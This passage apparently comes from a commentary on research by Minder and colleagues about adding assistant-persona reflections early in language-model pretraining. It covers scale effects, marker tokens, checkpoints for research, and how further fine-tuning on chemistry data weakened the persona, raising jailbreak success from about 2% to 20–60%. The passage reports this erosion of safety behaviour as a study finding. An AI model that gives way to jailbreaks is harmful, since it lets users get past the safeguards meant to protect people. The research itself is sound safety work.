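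Starting early helped much less in models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, where its advantage in the dilemmas was about 4 points over late reflections and 2 over the ordinary control. Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with scale, which is encouraging but based on only two model sizes. The tests compared the probabilities of fixed options because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. A model that prefers the better option in these tests might not act on that preference during a long task.

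Further training weakened the persona too. After 60,000 examples from a chemistry dataset, all the models made worse choices in the dilemmas, though the early-trained ones still did better than the others. The success rate of one set of jailbreaks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples largely prevented the damage.

### Is a narrower base model safer?

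This experiment gives no evidence that a base model has to lose other characters to become safer. The reflections added a character while the model kept learning from ordinary documents, including harmful ones. Skipping the harmful documents did not produce the same gains. In the smaller models, training on the reflections but not the surrounding documents left constitution scores close to those of the ordinary control. These results therefore give a developer who wants a better assistant little reason to aim for a narrower range of personas, although Minder and colleagues did not measure that range.

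The marker might even keep the assistant character from appearing unprompted. The researchers never trained the model to predict the marker, so the model should rarely start a reflection on its own. On the mixture account, a prompt without the marker should produce the other characters almost as before. Olmo 3's chats have no marker, so they lack this separation. But the marked reflections often appeared in the middle of documents, so some of their influence might spread to the surrounding text.

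There is still a conflict over when to add the persona. If developers add assistant text late, they can save a checkpoint beforehand and give researchers a cleaner model to study. If they add it from the first token, no such checkpoint exists, so researchers would need a separate control model trained without the persona, like the one Minder and colleagues trained. At frontier scale, that would mean paying for a second pretraining run or relying on a much smaller control.
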